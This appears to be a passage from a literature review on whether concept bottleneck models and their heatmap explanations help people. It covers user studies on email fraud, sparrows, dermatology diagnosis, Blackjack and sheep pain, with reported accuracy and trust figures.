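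*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asks people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and doesn't show them the similarity values that prototype models use. These objections matter less for the multiple-choice results with heatmaps. A more important difference for CBMs is that HIVE's heatmaps explained whole classes, while a concept heatmap comes with a name, such as "striped wing". Users can check whether the highlighted region fits the name. The name could help them notice a misplaced heatmap, but it could also make a plausible one more convincing.

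In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could spot a model that relied on a misleading cue. They trained models on images with a planted cue, such as a text tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background. Then 200 people judged whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They saw heatmaps, influential training images, scores from a concept method called TCAV, or predictions alone. TCAV measures how much a class score depends on a concept the user has chosen.

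None of the explanations helped people who hadn't been warned about possible cues. Among people who had been warned, only TCAV helped, and only when the cues were visible. In a separate test without users, heatmaps sometimes suggested that a model relied on a cue when it didn't.

A CBM is likely to have a similar weakness, because its class head assigns weights only to the concepts on its list. If the model relies on a hospital tag, the tag will not appear as a term in the sum. A concept heatmap might highlight the tag, but only if the user happens to inspect an image that contains one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives more reason for optimism about finding unknown cues, but its evidence comes from an automatic measure, which can detect differences that a person may not notice.

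### Concepts without heatmaps

The largest controlled study of CBMs tested concept explanations without heatmaps. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 363 people to identify fraudulent emails and 342 others to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items without feedback. The model was right on eight and wrong on two.

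| Support from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted class only | 81% | 79% |
| Class and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Class and six editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Showing the concepts did not significantly improve overall accuracy over showing the predicted class alone, but it helped people catch errors in the email task. When the model was wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the class.

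In the sparrow task, the benefit depended on using the editing feature. Participants changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. About a third never changed any, and excluding them raised the editing group's accuracy from 83% to 86%, significantly above the class-only group's 79%. More motivated people may have been more likely to edit, although the same exclusion made no difference in the email task. In both tasks, the people who edited concepts were slightly less inclined than the class-only group to think the system could outperform a novice.

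This study can't replace a test of heatmaps. Bogani and colleagues chose sparrow photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible and checked the labels by hand, so a participant could see that the model had failed to detect a striped chest without knowing which image region it had used. A heatmap would matter more when the concept score is right but comes from the wrong region, or when the user can't judge the concept unaided.

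The number of concepts may also limit how useful an explanation is. According to *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), Vikram Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in 2023 that people preferred to see no more than 32 concepts. That is far fewer than the 112 usually used for CUB. The limit of 32 reflects what people preferred, not how many concepts they can use without making mistakes.

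Earlier results on predicting the model's answers are mixed. Bogani and colleagues cite three studies in which concept explanations helped people predict or evaluate a model's outputs. Furby and colleagues cite two in which the explanations did poorly at helping people predict a model's answers or discover its biases.

### Adding heatmaps to the concepts

Few studies change only the heatmaps. Furby and colleagues did this with 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology. Each doctor diagnosed ten photographs as malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. All the doctors saw the CBM's diagnosis and concept scores and could edit the scores, but only half also saw heatmaps. The CBM was right on 70% of the photographs.

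| Measure | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Agreement with the model | 81.7% | 80.0% |
| "Understood the explanations" (1 to 5) | 3.33 | 4.20 |
| Overall rating of the explanations (0 to 1) | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Edits to concept scores | 82 | 11 |

With six doctors in each group, the difference in accuracy was four of 60 diagnoses. A one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.09, so the difference could reflect a real benefit or chance. The heatmaps didn't noticeably change how often doctors agreed with the model.

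Furby and colleagues suggest that doctors with heatmaps made fewer edits because the maps had already given them some insight into the concept scores. But a doctor who merely felt that the model made sense would also have less reason to test it. The edit counts are weak evidence for either explanation, since two doctors made almost 60 of the 93 edits.

The same researchers also had 104 people play Blackjack with advice from a CBM that recognised the cards. One version often misread aces and sevens because it had learned them from cards in a different style. With this inaccurate model, players who had heatmaps chose the right move more often than those who could only edit concepts. Among players who made no edits, for example, those with heatmaps chose correctly 83.5% of the time and those without 75.7%. With the accurate model, heatmaps did not improve players' choices. Each group had only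 13 people, and anyone who can read playing cards can spot a misread ace without a heatmap.

Some designers assume that their explanations help users but haven't tested this. For example, Fang and colleagues write that their generated maps let end users validate a model's concepts, but they evaluated the maps without users.

### Trials with dermatologists

Image-based explanations appear in 17 of the 26 skin cancer papers reviewed in *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, and Grad-CAM is the most frequent method.

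In 2024, Chanda and colleagues ran a much larger trial than Furby and colleagues, with 116 clinicians. Their model detects features that dermatologists use, such as black dots at the edge of a lesion, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. It is therefore a CBM with a simple counting rule as its class head. Clinicians first diagnosed images alone, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis, the named features and outlines of the regions where the model had supposedly found them.

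The model's diagnosis alone raised the clinicians' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracies on melanomas and harmless moles, from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding the explanations raised it to 73.2%, which was not a significant improvement. The explanations did significantly increase the clinicians' trust in the model's decisions, by 17.5%, and their confidence in their own diagnoses, by 12.3%.

Clinicians also agreed with the model more often when they saw explanations. When its diagnosis was wrong, their agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%. This increase could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9 points), but the trial provides no evidence that the explanations helped clinicians reject wrong diagnoses.

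The outlined regions came from Grad-CAM maps that the researchers had trained to match regions that dermatologists had marked. This training makes the maps plausible, but Yan and colleagues' experiments on birds showed that training a map to highlight particular regions may barely change what the concept score depends on. Chanda and colleagues scrambled the highlighted pixels and measured the change in output, but they don't report editing other parts of the lesion as a control.

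In a second trial, reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists did improve with explanations, from 79.9% to 82.7%. Accuracy rose for 34, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. This time the model displayed only its most confident explanation, and the participants didn't have to rate their trust and confidence. Either change may have made the explanations easier to use.

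Some of the improvement could also come from practice, because the dermatologists always saw the images without explanations first and then saw the same images again at least two weeks later. The model had also changed. It now predicted the diagnosis and the features as separate outputs, so the features on the screen no longer determined the diagnosis.

Neither trial tested the named features and the outlined regions separately, so the feature names alone might have produced a similar benefit.

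### Checking explanations of pain in sheep

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, ran an unusually detailed test of an explanation meant to show farm workers why a model predicted that a sheep was in pain. Their dataset has 484 images of sheep faces labelled with no, moderate or severe pain. Each image also has labels for the location of the eyes, ears and nose and the state of each part, such as "ear rotated" or "eye partly closed".

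Their first model compared each part of a sheep's face with phrases from a clinical pain scale. It produced tidy attention maps and fluent sentences about the face, but removing a phrase changed the prediction's score by only about 0.0001. The maps looked tidy because a fixed rule allowed each part to use only the four phrases written for it, and the model gave all four nearly equal weight.

The researchers then built a CBM that predicts pain from eight concept scores alone. Its agreement with the true pain levels was 0.524, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first model had scored 0.578, and a model without explanations had scored 0.609.

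They checked the concepts against the labels for each part of the face. The CBM named 80.1% of the states correctly. Always choosing the most common state for each part would score higher, at 86.9%, but would never find a sign of pain. The CBM found 58.7% of the partly closed eyes and 52.5% of the rotated ears, although only 14.2% of eyes and 9.1% of ears were in those states.

When the researchers trained the CBM without concept labels, its agreement on pain was almost unchanged, at 0.528, but its concept accuracy fell to 10.9%. An intervention test would still have shown that the prediction depended on the eight scores, even though the scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

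Another experiment removed the step in which the CBM combines features from the eyes, ears and nose before scoring any concept. With this step, the eye score partly describes the rest of the face. Without it, concept accuracy rose to 91.1%, but agreement on pain fell to 0.446. A farm worker who wants a score based only on the eye would therefore have to use the version that detects pain less accurately.

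The nose scores show that an explanation can point to the right body part and still be wrong. The dataset contains only one example of the most severe nose state, a tense muzzle in an extended V shape. In 12 test images, the model predicted this state for six of the 11 noses, all of which were labeled as having a relaxed muzzle. It then used this supposed sign of severe pain as evidence that the sheep was not in pain. The model had probably learned another nose feature common in healthy sheep. A heatmap on the nose would look correct, and only the concept's name would reveal the contradiction. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán found the contradiction by comparing the scores with the labels, but they didn't test whether a farm worker would notice it.
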